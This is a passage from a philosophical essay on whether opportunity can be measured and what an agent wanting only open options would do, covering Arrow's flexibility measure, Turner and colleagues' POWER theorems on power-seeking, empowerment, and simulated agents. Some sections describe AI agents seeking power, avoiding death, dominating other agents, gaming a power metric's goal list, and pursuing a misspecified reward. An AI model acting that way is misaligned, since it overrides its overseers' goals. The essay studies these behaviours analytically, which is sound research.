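Robert Sugden agrees with Carter that opportunity is valuable as such, but argues that nobody can measure it. He grants that Carter has a coherent measure of change in the world, if change means the movement of physical objects. "But why privilege physics?" he asks. A biologist or an artist would find different amounts of change in the same events. Sugden thinks that any measure of opportunity must either be arbitrary or rest on assumptions about what people normally or reasonably want to choose, which would bias it against people who want something original.

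Carter answers by distinguishing three properties. A definition is value-free if it contains no ethical terms, value-neutral to the extent that it doesn't imply that one ethical position is better than another, and value-independent if people can justify it without appealing to ethics. Carter thinks Sugden has shown only that no measure of freedom is value-independent. He can accept this, since he has ethical reasons for choosing a physical measure. He says the measure only has to be value-free to capture the value of freedom as such.

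Garnett suspects that this misses Sugden's point. If we value opportunity because it leaves room for originality, we seem to need a measure that favours no outlook anyone might ever come to have, and no such measure is possible. But Garnett thinks Carter is ultimately right. Anyone who values opportunity for a reason can use that reason to decide how to measure it. People can then argue about which measure is best without concluding that measurement is impossible.

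This solution works for a government that wants its citizens to be free so that they can correct their mistakes. It works less well for a person who wants options purely as an end, because she has no further purpose to guide her. Suppose Brenda could exchange her inspector's licence for a licence to blast rock. By Carter's measure she should probably accept, since blasting rock moves far more material than inspecting a bridge. An artist might advise her differently. If she wants only to have more options, her desire gives her no basis for deciding.

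She can make the desire definite by choosing a standpoint. She could compare the licences by what she cares about, but then the comparison depends largely on her other desires. She could adopt Carter's physical measure, though probably few people want to be able to move as much matter as possible. Or she could use a measure such as POWER, but then she must decide which possible goals to include.

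Some comparisons don't depend on the standpoint. If Brenda loses her licence and gains nothing in return, then on any reasonable way of counting she has fewer options than before, or just as many if options are grouped very broadly. So her wish not to lose what she has is fairly definite, even if her wish for more is not. But renewing the licence costs a fee that she could have spent on a day at the seaside. To know whether renewing leaves her with more options, she has to decide how being able to inspect a bridge compares with being able to go to the seaside.

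## Power as average attainable value, and whose goals are averaged

Economists compare sets of options by asking how well each would serve the goals a person might have, and computer scientists have built measures of power on the same idea. These measures make it much more definite what someone who desires useful options wants. But they require a list of goals, and the results depend on which goals are included.

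### Booking a table before knowing one's appetite

Suppose Brenda is booking a restaurant for next month. On the night, she is equally likely to want fish or lamb. The dish she wants will be worth 1 to her and the other 0. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.5, because she has an even chance of wanting fish. A restaurant that serves both is worth 1, because she can order whichever she wants. Adding lamb to the fish menu therefore raises the restaurant's value to her by 0.5, even though she may not order it.

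This surplus disappears if she already knows that she will want fish, because both restaurants are then worth 1. It also disappears if she has to order when she books, because she would have to guess, and the longer menu would be worth 0.5, the same as the shorter one.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options and later take one item from it. Someone with settled tastes values a set at the value of its best member, so she values two sets combined only as much as the better of the two. Kreps considered people who never think a set worse for containing more, and who may strictly prefer the combined set to either set alone. His theorem represents their choices as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

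Kenneth Arrow turned this into a measure of freedom in 1995. As Foster (2010) explains in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Arrow gave each possible taste a probability, took the value of the best option under each taste, and averaged:

freedom of a set = p₁ × (value of its best option under taste 1) + p₂ × (value of its best option under taste 2) + …

Arrow argued that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". If one taste is certain, the formula gives the value of the best option, and the other options add nothing. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow still "mildly" favoured interpreting freedom as flexibility.

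Kreps's theorem shows that someone who prefers longer menus chooses *as if* she were uncertain about her future tastes, but it doesn't establish that she is. Nehring, in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, allows that such preferences may come either from uncertainty about future tastes or from an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice.

Choices between menus don't fully reveal the goals behind them either. Brenda might think she has a one in four chance of wanting fish, which would then be worth 2 to her, and a three in four chance of wanting lamb, which would then be worth two thirds. Each dish alone is still worth 0.5 in advance, and the two together are still worth 1, so she would choose between menus exactly as before. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, got more definite results by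 giving people a richer set of things to choose from. But Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, pointed out that existing models of this kind could not separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about how likely those tastes are, and proposed separating them by looking at how her choices between menus depend on information.

### Scoring a situation by what one could do from it

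Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the world as a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A goal is a reward function, which assigns every state a number for how good it is to be there. Their measure, POWER, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(R, s) − R(s)]

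where:

- s is the state whose power they want to measure;
- R is a goal, and E is the average over goals, weighted by a goal distribution;
- γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much;
- V(R, s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent with goal R could expect if it started from s;
- R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it.

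The factor (1 − γ) / γ turns the total into a reward per step. If an agent can move at once to a state that gives reward r at each step and stay there, its discounted future rewards are γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr / (1 − γ), and multiplying this sum by the factor gives r.

Like Arrow's measure, POWER takes the best attainable result for each possible goal and then averages over the goals. If we treat Brenda's two restaurants as states, and wanting fish and wanting lamb as equally weighted goals, POWER gives the same values of 0.5 and 1.

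Turner and colleagues calculate some POWER values for the case where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent at a dead end can only stay there, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can stay or move to one other state and remain there gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3.

The chance that n independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 all fall below t is tⁿ, so the largest of them averages n / (n + 1). Three lasting options therefore give an average of 3/4, and the hundredth option raises the average by only about 0.0001.

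In the finite worlds that Turner and colleagues study, POWER has a maximum, so a desire for it could in principle be completely satisfied. A state has maximum POWER if the agent can get from there to any state in one step and stay in whichever it chooses. Few people will ever be in that position, but the existence of a maximum bears on the complaint that nobody could satisfy a desire for options because there is always one more to add.

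POWER also depends on how long an option lasts. Suppose Brenda can stay at home for good or take a one-year job, but must spend at least a year at home after each year of work. If she cares almost as much about later years as about the next one, her POWER is about 0.58, which is more than she would have with a dead end but less than with two lasting options.

V(R, s) assumes the agent will find the best course of action, which can overstate the agent's power. Anyone who walks into a newsagent's could pick the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues agree that it seems wrong to say she has the power to win the lottery. Their second version of POWER uses the best course of action the agent knows about. In their example, the agent doesn't know how to reach two of the five final outcomes. If the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, its score is 3/4, compared with 5/6 under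 full knowledge. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses a similar restriction. Its measure is roughly the number of goals a person can choose to reach, given what she knows, how well she can reason and what other people do. If Brenda has forgotten about a savings account, it adds nothing to her power on these versions until she rediscovers it.

### A dead end that scores 0.8

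Real goals favor some states over others, whereas independent random rewards treat every state alike. Suppose the possible goals are being at A, being at B and being at C, with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and each is worth 1 if achieved and 0 otherwise. An agent that can reach A or B, but not C, scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while an agent permanently stuck at C scores 0.8.

With equal weights the order reverses, and the agent with a choice scores 2/3 while the stuck agent scores 1/3. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the weights, and point out that if the only goal with any weight is to be in the dead end, then the dead end has the greatest possible POWER.

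They nevertheless prove that states with more options have at least as much POWER for "most" goal distributions, in a special sense of "most". Shuffling the three weights among the three goals shows how this works. When the large weight falls on A or B, the agent with a choice scores 0.9 and the stuck agent scores 0.1. The stuck agent does better only when the large weight falls on C, so the agent with a choice does better in two of the three arrangements.

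The theorem covers shuffles of the rewards over every state in the world, and it holds for any goal distribution with bounded rewards. Suppose one state's options include a copy of another's, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the second set of options into part of the first. Then the first state has more power than the second under at least as many shuffles as it has less.

This gives a clear sense to the claim that a position with more options is useful for most goals, but it doesn't show that the position is more useful for Brenda's goals, or for anybody's. Every arrangement counts equally, including arrangements that describe no creature that has ever lived, though Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier than others. If almost everything Brenda cares about is at C, she is in the minority, and leaving C for a place that suits most other arrangements wouldn't help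 her. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results from agents that always choose optimally to many other ways of making decisions, but this doesn't determine which goals to give weight to.

A state can also have a high average value without being the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. The northern state offers more choice, and its lasting outcomes include those of the north-eastern state. But going north is the best move for only a third of goals and a detour for the rest.

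The assumption that rewards are independent also matters. If an agent's liking for each of fifty merlots were an independent random number, Garnett's merlot list would score 50/51. But people who dislike one merlot usually dislike the others. If an agent always liked all fifty equally, the list would score 1/2, the same as a single bottle, while two wines liked independently would score 2/3. A goal distribution can therefore capture the value of variety, but only if someone specifies which likings are correlated.

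### Measures that leave goals out

Someone who wants options as an end might hope to avoid all this by measuring them without mentioning goals. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) worked out the consequences of one such attempt, starting from three principles.

1. Any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
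3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together these principles imply that the set with more options always offers more freedom. Under the first principle, being able only to walk offers as much freedom as being able only to swim. Under the third, the two remain equal if we add cycling to both, so walking or cycling is equal to swimming or cycling. Repeating such steps shows that all pairs are equal. The second principle ranks every pair above every single option, and the same reasoning extends to larger sets. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the result "naive".

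Foster traces it mainly to the first principle. When he weakens the other two, only a few rankings remain possible. We can count options, count them only up to some limit, or say that all sets offer the same freedom. The first principle implies that a woman who can only stay in bed is exactly as free as a woman who can only go for a walk. That is reasonable if we know only that the options are different, which is how Foster interprets it, but it is harder to accept once we know what people want.

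He also shows that Arrow's average can rank menus exactly as counting their options does. Suppose a person is equally likely to rank fish, lamb and soup in any order, and a dish is worth 3 if she ranks it first, 2 if second and 1 if third. A menu with one dish is then worth 2 on average, a menu with two is worth 8/3, and the full menu is worth 3. Someone who counts options because she doesn't want to favour any goal therefore ranks menus just like someone who is completely ignorant of what she will want.

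Empowerment also leaves goals out, but it measures influence instead of counting options directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S)

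Here A is the agent's next n actions and S is the state it ends up in. I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much one could learn about the state from knowing the actions. "Max" means the highest value that any way of choosing actions would give. This maximum only scores the situation, and it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

If an agent faces four doors that lead to four different rooms, its empowerment over one step is 2 bits, because 2² = 4. If two of the doors lead to the same room, its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. If a gust of wind determines which room the agent ends up in, regardless of which door the agent chooses, its empowerment is 0.

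The agent that can reach A or B and the agent stuck at C show how the measures differ.

| Measure | Can reach A or B | Stuck at C |
|---|---|---|
| POWER with equal weights | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| POWER with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Number of options | 2 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can misjudge how much control an agent has. The measure requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples the score depends on whether that number is odd or even.

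Another of their examples resembles two coach tours. On both, Brenda can have lunch in either of two towns and dinner in either of two others. On the first tour, her choice of lunch settles where she has dinner, while on the second she can choose each meal separately. Empowerment gives the tours the same score, because on each she can reach two places at lunchtime and two at dinnertime. But if she likes the first lunch and the second dinner, only the second tour lets her have both, and its POWER is higher for most goal distributions.

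Turner and colleagues grant that one could repair empowerment by looking at whole journeys instead of end points, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this. In their version, the first tour gives Brenda 1 bit because it allows two possible journeys, and the second gives her 2 bits because it allows four.

This repair doesn't help with influence over things that nobody cares about. If Brenda has a panel that switches a thousand lamps on and off separately, she can make 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so the panel gives her 1,000 bits of empowerment. A panel with four buttons that fetch lunch, a taxi, a nurse or her sister gives her 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, even when the less empowering device would let a person attain every goal on the list and the other device's extra influence helps with none of them. Someone who wanted empowerment as an end would prefer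 the lamps. That desire is clear, but it would be odd to call it a desire for *useful* options.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that, unlike empowerment, refers to goals. For each goal on a list, the measure takes the probability that a person would attain it if she pursued it. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. If she could be sure of attaining any one of four goals, she has 2 bits of power. The exponent favours reliability. If it is 2, two goals that she has an even chance each of attaining together add half as much to the sum as one that she is sure to attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes its power metrics as functions of the "effective number of goals humans can attain".

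Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that scores for empowerment and goal attainment were correlated in random simulated environments. But the measures they compared ranked the same state highest only about half the time, even though the researchers had designed these environments to exclude the worst conflicts.

Heitzig and Potham's measure needs no weights, because it doesn't depend on which goal the person actually has. But somebody still has to write the list of goals. Adding a goal raises Brenda's score only if she can attain it. If the list includes a separate goal for every bridge in the county, her licence will look very valuable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system designed to maximise such a measure can game the choice of goals.

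### Whose goals make Brenda's options useful?

Brenda could average over her present goals. She would like to see Lisbon and she worries about her sister's heating, so her savings would score well. Her licence would score almost nothing, because she doesn't want to work. If she wants to keep it because it is useful, the goals that make it useful must be goals other than her present ones.

The goals being averaged could be ones she may have later, weighted by how likely they are. Her licence would then score a little, because she might get bored and want to use it. They could also be other people's goals, since drivers want safe bridges. The power metrics in *A Fair Objective* rely mostly on statistics about human goals in general, so they don't need data about what a particular person might want. Or she could include every goal anyone could conceivably have, but then her licence would be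 useful partly because it would help a saboteur get at the bolts.

None of these choices is uniquely correct, but the choice needn't be arbitrary for Brenda. When she calls her licence useful, she probably has in mind the sorts of things that people around her want, such as earning some money or making a bridge safe. That gives a rough goal distribution. A critic may object that the desire still has no definite content, but the roughness is no more of a problem here than it is for Nora, who can want tea without having decided how strong it should be.

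Brenda can use goals to score her options without wanting the options for the sake of those goals, because the weights on the goals don't have to be predictions. If the weights are probabilities, she is insuring herself. But they can also be a standard for comparing options, like the points in a decathlon.

Whether Brenda's weights are probabilities or a standard of comparison can matter when she gets new information. Suppose she becomes certain that she will never again want to inspect a bridge. If her weights are probabilities, the weight on inspecting bridges falls to zero and she should lose interest in the licence, just as the lamb on the menu became worthless once she knew she would want fish. If they are a standard of comparison, she can believe the news and still score the licence as she did before. The same average can therefore describe an instrumental desire or a final one.

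Patrick Suppes thought it natural in some situations to care more about future freedom of decision than about current expected utility (*Maximizing Freedom of Decision*). This preference is compatible with either a final or an instrumental desire for options, because someone who wants options as insurance may also give up something now to keep them.

If the weights are only a standard, an agent with no other desires has no other goals to get them from, so they would have to be part of its desire for options from the start. "A final desire for useful options" therefore describes many different desires, one for each goal distribution. Two agents could both fit the description and disagree about whether it is better to be stuck at C.

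They would still agree about some things. Foster compares sets of options using a list of possible tastes but no weights. One set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, for every taste on the list, its best option is at least as good. His example is Kamala, who on some nights wants a film with lots of dancing and few fights, and on other nights wants the reverse. In either mood, she does better choosing between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than choosing between two films in the middle. Foster notes that one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when Arrow's average ranks it at least as high for all possible probabilities of the tastes.

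Experiments with artificial agents also provide some evidence that different goals can make the same things worth preserving. Turner gave agents a task in simple grid worlds and penalised them for changing their ability to achieve other goals. The agents still completed the task and avoided needless damage, even when he generated the other goals at random.

Arrow would not have been satisfied with effective freedom, because it leaves many sets unranked and he thought that a usable concept of freedom must rank them all. But a desire can have definite content without ranking everything. Whatever weights Brenda uses, she can't gain by losing her licence for nothing. She needs the weights only to decide whether the licence is worth the renewal fee.

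## What an agent would do if open options were all it wanted

Brenda also wants lunch and a holiday, so her desire for options never determines her behaviour by itself. We can find out how an agent with only that desire would behave by imagining one in a world small enough to work out by hand.

The agent starts at a hub with three doors, A, B and C. Each door leads into a room that the agent can never leave. At each step, the agent can go through a door or wait at the hub. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, so a reward of 1 per step that begins next step and never stops is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

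### A planner, an insurer and a hoarder

The planner knows that room A gives a reward of 1 per step and that everywhere else gives none. It leaves for room A at once and gets a total reward of 9. Each step of waiting would reduce the reward it could still get by a tenth.

The insurer also cares only about the rewards in the rooms, but it doesn't know them yet. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the insurer will learn all three rewards next step. The hub gives no reward. If the insurer leaves now, it has to choose a room blindly and can expect 1/2 per step, which is worth 4.5. If it waits a step, it can choose the best of the three rooms, which gives 3/4 per step on average. The rewards then start a step later, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 × 3/4 = 6.075. The insurer therefore waits one step and then leaves.

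The hoarder's reward at each step is the POWER of the place it is in, regardless of the rewards the rooms give. POWER measures how well the agent could do from that place, averaged over many possible goals. Here the possible goals give each of the four places an independent random reward between 0 and 1. From the hub, the agent can settle in any of the four places, including the hub itself, so the hub's POWER is 4/5, the average of the best of four random rewards. A room's POWER is 1/2 because the agent can only stay there. Staying at the hub forever is worth 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and leaving now is worth 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3.

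| | Leave now | Wait one step, then leave | Never leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Insurer | 4.5 | 6.075 | 0 |
| Hoarder | 5.3 | 5.57 | 8 |

The hoarder never leaves the hub, because a step there is always worth 0.3 more than a step in a room. It is the only one of the three agents that behaves like Simmel's miser.

The hoarder and the insurer behave identically at the first step, since both wait. Their behavior differs only once the insurer gets its news. If the news took longer to arrive, the insurer would wait up to three steps for it but not four, because a four-step delay would outweigh the value of the information. The hoarder would keep waiting for any number of steps.

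A long wait is still poor evidence of hoarding. If the news has a one in four chance of arriving at each step, waiting until it comes is worth about 4.7 to the insurer, compared with 4.5 for leaving. The comparison is the same after twenty steps without news as it was at the start. Brenda's years of unused renewals could be the same kind of waiting.

If the hoarder also wanted something other than open options, it would give up options for enough of that thing. For example, if room A also contained something worth *x* per step to the hoarder, leaving would be worth 0.5 + *x* per step, and it would leave if *x* were more than 0.3.

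### Keeping options and getting more of them

The hoarder stays where it is, whereas people who talk about seeking power usually mean getting more of it. The hoarder stays partly because its world contains nothing to collect, but also because an agent that wants POWER has a much stronger reason to keep options than to acquire them.

In a world without chance, anything an agent could do from a new position it could also do from its old one, by moving to the new one first. So moving can raise its POWER only by saving time. With a discount rate γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula implies that a single step can raise POWER by at most 0.1, whereas stepping through a door lowers the hoarder's POWER by 0.3. Turner and colleagues prove a related result: if an agent can move between two positions in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1,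 the most a step can add approaches 0.

An extremely patient hoarder would therefore see little point in earning money that it could earn just as easily later. Similarly, if Brenda could get her licence back at any time by filling in a form, she would lose very little POWER by letting it lapse. Accumulating makes more sense for an agent that is impatient, can look only a few steps ahead, or has rivals who might take the resources first. Hobbes used this last reason to explain why people who want only security keep acquiring power.

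### Whether the hoarder is consistent

One complaint against a final desire for options was that it might lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The hoarder can't have such preferences, because it gives every place a number and ranks courses of action by their discounted totals, and a numerical ranking can't be circular. If an action's results depend on chance, it uses the average total. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice, requires nothing more. The hoarder also doesn't change its mind along the way, because the calculation comes out the same at every step.

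An agent that wants only open options can still look inconsistent, because it turns down rooms A, B and C to keep the chance of having one of them. If we describe outcomes only by which room the agent ends up in, a chance it will never take is worthless. The agent's choices make sense only if having the doors open counts as part of the outcome.

John Broome worried in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that this kind of move makes consistency too easy to achieve. His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering but not if he has turned down Rome, so these are two different outcomes and his preferences aren't circular. But anybody could explain away any circular preferences like this, so requiring consistency would rule nothing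 out.

The hoarder is in a better position than Maurice because its scores were fixed before it made any choices, and they rule out many actions. If one door locked permanently, the hub's score would fall from 4/5 to 3/4. Locking a second and a third would lower it to 2/3 and then 1/2. So a hoarder that paid somebody to lock a door, or walked into room B for no reason, would be acting against its own ranking. It could defend the choice only by inventing a new distinction afterwards.

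Broome suggested that we should count two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other because of how they differ. A critic could use this rule against the hoarder by arguing that it can't matter whether a door is open if nobody will ever go through it. But to apply the rule, the critic must first decide whether unused options are worth wanting, and Brenda's neighbours disagree about that. The critic would then be accusing the hoarder of being foolish for wanting something worthless, not of having attitudes that clash.

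### When the agent's own goal is the only one

The hoarder's POWER depends on goals it doesn't have. Suppose we remove those goals and average over only its own goal. Since all it wants is POWER, its POWER now measures how well it can get POWER. The derivation below uses Turner and colleagues' formula but is not theirs.

Let R(s) be the value the agent places on being in state s for one step, and V(s) the largest discounted total it can get from s onwards. With only one goal there is nothing to average, so the formula becomes

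R(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (V(s) − R(s))

An agent in one of the rooms stays there for ever, so V = R / (1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR / (1 − γ), and multiplying that by (1 − γ) / γ gives R. The equation therefore says only that

R = R

Any number satisfies the equation. If the agent values room A at 7, then V is 70, V − R is 63, and a ninth of 63 is 7. A value of −2 also works.

The hub's value is slightly more constrained, because it has to be at least as high as the best room's. Suppose room A is worth 7 and the hub 3. The agent would then leave for room A, so V at the hub would be 3 + 63 = 66, and the formula would give the hub 7 instead of 3. A hub value of 7 would satisfy the formula, but so would 1,000. The desire therefore doesn't determine whether the agent strongly wants to stay at the hub or doesn't care where it is.

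So the objection that the desire has no definite content is correct for this agent, because its options are useful only for getting other options, like a currency that buys only other currencies.

An independent goal removes the problem. Let g(s) be the reward from some other goal, such as warmth, and suppose the agent values warmth and also gives its POWER a weight k, which is at least 0 but below 1:

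R(s) = g(s) + k × POWER(s)

In a room, POWER equals R, so R = g + kR, and therefore

R = g / (1 − k)

If g is 1 and k is 0.5, the equation R = g + kR gives R = 2, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The weight k has to be below 1. At k = 1 the equation becomes R = g + R, which has no solution unless g is 0, in which case every value of R is a solution.

The agent now has a definite desire, but it doesn't hoard options. Suppose k is 0.5 and only room A is warm, so g is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Room A is then worth 2 per step and the hub 1. Leaving at once gives 1 + 18 = 19 and staying at the hub gives 10, so the agent leaves, just as the planner did.

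This is no accident. Let N be the best total the agent can expect from the next step onwards. Its POWER is then (1 − γ)N, so

V(s) = g(s) + k(1 − γ)N + γN = g(s) + (γ + k(1 − γ))N

An agent that cared only about warmth and had a discount rate of γ + k(1 − γ) would have the same equation. In the example, that rate is 0.95 instead of 0.9, so room A is worth 1 / 0.05 = 20 in total and the hub 0.95 × 20 = 19, as before. Wanting power to achieve a goal you already know you have therefore amounts to being more patient about that goal.

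Reginster said that the will to power gets its content from another desire, and the same is true of a hoarder's desire for open options. But another desire of the hoarder's own is not enough, because the average has to include goals that the hoarder is not simply going to pursue. Even a small share of such goals fixes the values of the rooms. If a fraction w < 1 of the average goes to the hoarder's own goal and the rest to independent goals that give a room a POWER of h, then R = wR + (1 − w)h, so R = h.

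### What simulated agents have done

Researchers have built agents that resemble the hoarder, although most of them maximise empowerment, the measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its later situation, rather than POWER. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) proposed empowerment as a utility that an agent could have in any environment, without anyone designing a task for it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent takes whichever action leads to the highest empowerment at the next step. The agent's empowerment rises until it reaches a local peak, where any small move would lower it.

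Supporters often defend this approach as a kind of insurance. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty because the shot could go either way. But the goalkeeper dives once the ball is on its way. An agent that wanted only to keep its options open would dive only if conceding a goal somehow reduced them. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) treats power-seeking as a possible intrinsic motive as well as an instrumental one. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that cares only about reward may be indifferent between them, while an empowerment-seeker prefers the region it can control more. Yet the paper explains this preference by the better chance of discovering valuable strategies there, which again makes control useful as insurance rather than desirable for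 its own sake.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, put an empowerment-maximising agent in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent's energy ran down over time. It settled in the middle of one room, from which it could reach the most places within five steps, and left only to get food when its energy was low. Another agent, rewarded for taking varied and unpredictable paths, visited all four rooms.

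The two kinds of agent also differed when they had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The empowerment-maximiser kept the pole close to upright, where small pushes can send it either way, while the other agent swung it from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed the swinging agent's objective, so they had an interest in making its rival look dull, but the hub example also leads us to expect an empowerment-maximiser to be dull. The swinging agent cares about having plenty of open paths too, but it wants them so that it can use them to keep moving.

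Some empowerment-maximisers change their surroundings rather than sit still. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put one in a world of movable blocks with a stream of lava. It picked up a block because carrying one gave it more options, and later laid the block across the lava because by then that gave it even more. It built this bridge without planning to, since it compared only the situations one step away, scoring each by what it could do in the following fifteen steps. It also avoided dying, even though there was no penalty for death, because a dead agent can't influence anything.

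When it laid the block down, the agent gave up one option to get others, much as a miser sells one investment to buy a better one.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes having options from using them. It describes a hiker who could climb to a peak and stay there, or walk down one of the many trails that start from it. It calls the first "being in control" and the second "actively exerting control", and shows that they require different policies. It also proves that in some continuous worlds a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost no help in getting the rewards an agent turns out to want. An agent that accumulates empowerment may therefore not be well prepared to pursue those rewards.

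Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained both sorts of policy in much larger worlds than earlier work had used. One policy moved towards states with high empowerment, and a second set of policies, called skills, produced distinguishable results from wherever the first had arrived. A simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of its arena and stayed there until the skills sent it off in different directions. A robot arm moved behind some blocks and stayed close until the skills made it knock them about. Ji and colleagues describe the first policy as accruing power and the skills as spending it.

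But the researchers' procedure, not the empowerment-seeking policy, determined when the agent started using its options. Partway through each run, the procedure switched from that policy to the skills, which had a different objective.

Their results in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, come closer to showing an agent use up what it has. The empowerment-seeking agent gathered wood, used it to build a crafting table, and then made tools. It reached seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in each run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier methods that explored without a task. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn such complex crafting. Making a table uses up wood that the agent could have kept, but a table makes it possible to build other things.

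The researchers also had to decide which options counted. In Crafter they measured empowerment only over what the agent was carrying, because they didn't want the agent to seek precise control over its health, which might have meant learning how to lower it. When they measured the four-legged robot's empowerment only by the position of a football, the robot went to stand by the ball instead of going to the middle of the arena.

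A research agenda from September 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck playing with one controllable object that has many states, a problem it calls "camping on a toy". It suggests that other agents might interrupt this by making the toy's behaviour less predictable, but that the agents might instead each settle on a toy and leave one another alone.

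Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of such agents in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. In one simulation, an elastic cord joined two pendulums, each using a motor to try to maximise its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one down through the cord. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand upright at once, though each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated its partner. In another, 125 agents moved in a flock, with a built-in tendency to turn to match their neighbours. Left to that tendency, they soon all headed the same way and lost most of their individual control. When each maximised its own empowerment, they formed two streams moving in opposite directions.

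These studies report no case of an agent giving up options for anything except more options, unless a different objective took over. The formulas more or less guarantee this, so the simulations are not independent evidence of what a mind with this desire would do. They are more useful for showing that the desire can produce complicated behaviour, such as building a bridge, when an agent has to create its own options.

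### Wanting a means as an end

The hoarder resembles an agent trained to value a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a world with three states: a waiting area, a stepping stone and a goal. A step on the stepping stone gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a large positive reward. The agent then returns to the waiting area, where it usually waits a long time before it can try again.

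Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and getting out of the waiting area takes a hundred steps on average. An agent that goes round as fast as it can averages a reward of roughly 1 per step. If the trainer mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for each step spent on the stepping stone, the agent does better by standing there forever, so it does. By the trainer's real standard, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

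Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this sort is enough if the goal is sufficiently valuable and hard to revisit. They also explain how the confusion could arise. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she likes vegetables.

The agent on the stepping stone has made no mistake by the standard it was trained on, and it wants something different from what the hoarder wants. It wouldn't mind if somebody bricked up the way to the goal, whereas the hoarder would mind if somebody locked the doors. The stone is useful, but the agent doesn't want it for its usefulness, so the agent fits the label reading. The hoarder's reward depends on what the doors allow it to do, so it at least behaves as we would expect on the ground reading.

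Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that people pursue means more considerately than ends. A baker who wants only a chocolate cake won't care if the oven melts after the cake is done. But while she is out buying cocoa, she does care about the oven, because the cocoa is no use to her without it. An instrumental goal comes with an implicit condition that pursuing it mustn't spoil the other things needed for the final goal.

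A final desire for options looks instrumental by this test. The hoarder would look after the oven, the eggs and the milk, since each keeps some option open. Unlike the baker, it would break an egg only if doing so opened up more options.

The difference is clearer when other people are involved. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a restaurant whose chefs care only about its long-term success. Each leaves clean plates and counter space for the others, because any of them may need these for the next order. A chef who wanted options for himself as an end would not have that reason to share. He might lock the plates in his own cupboard, much as the stronger pendulum held the weaker one down.

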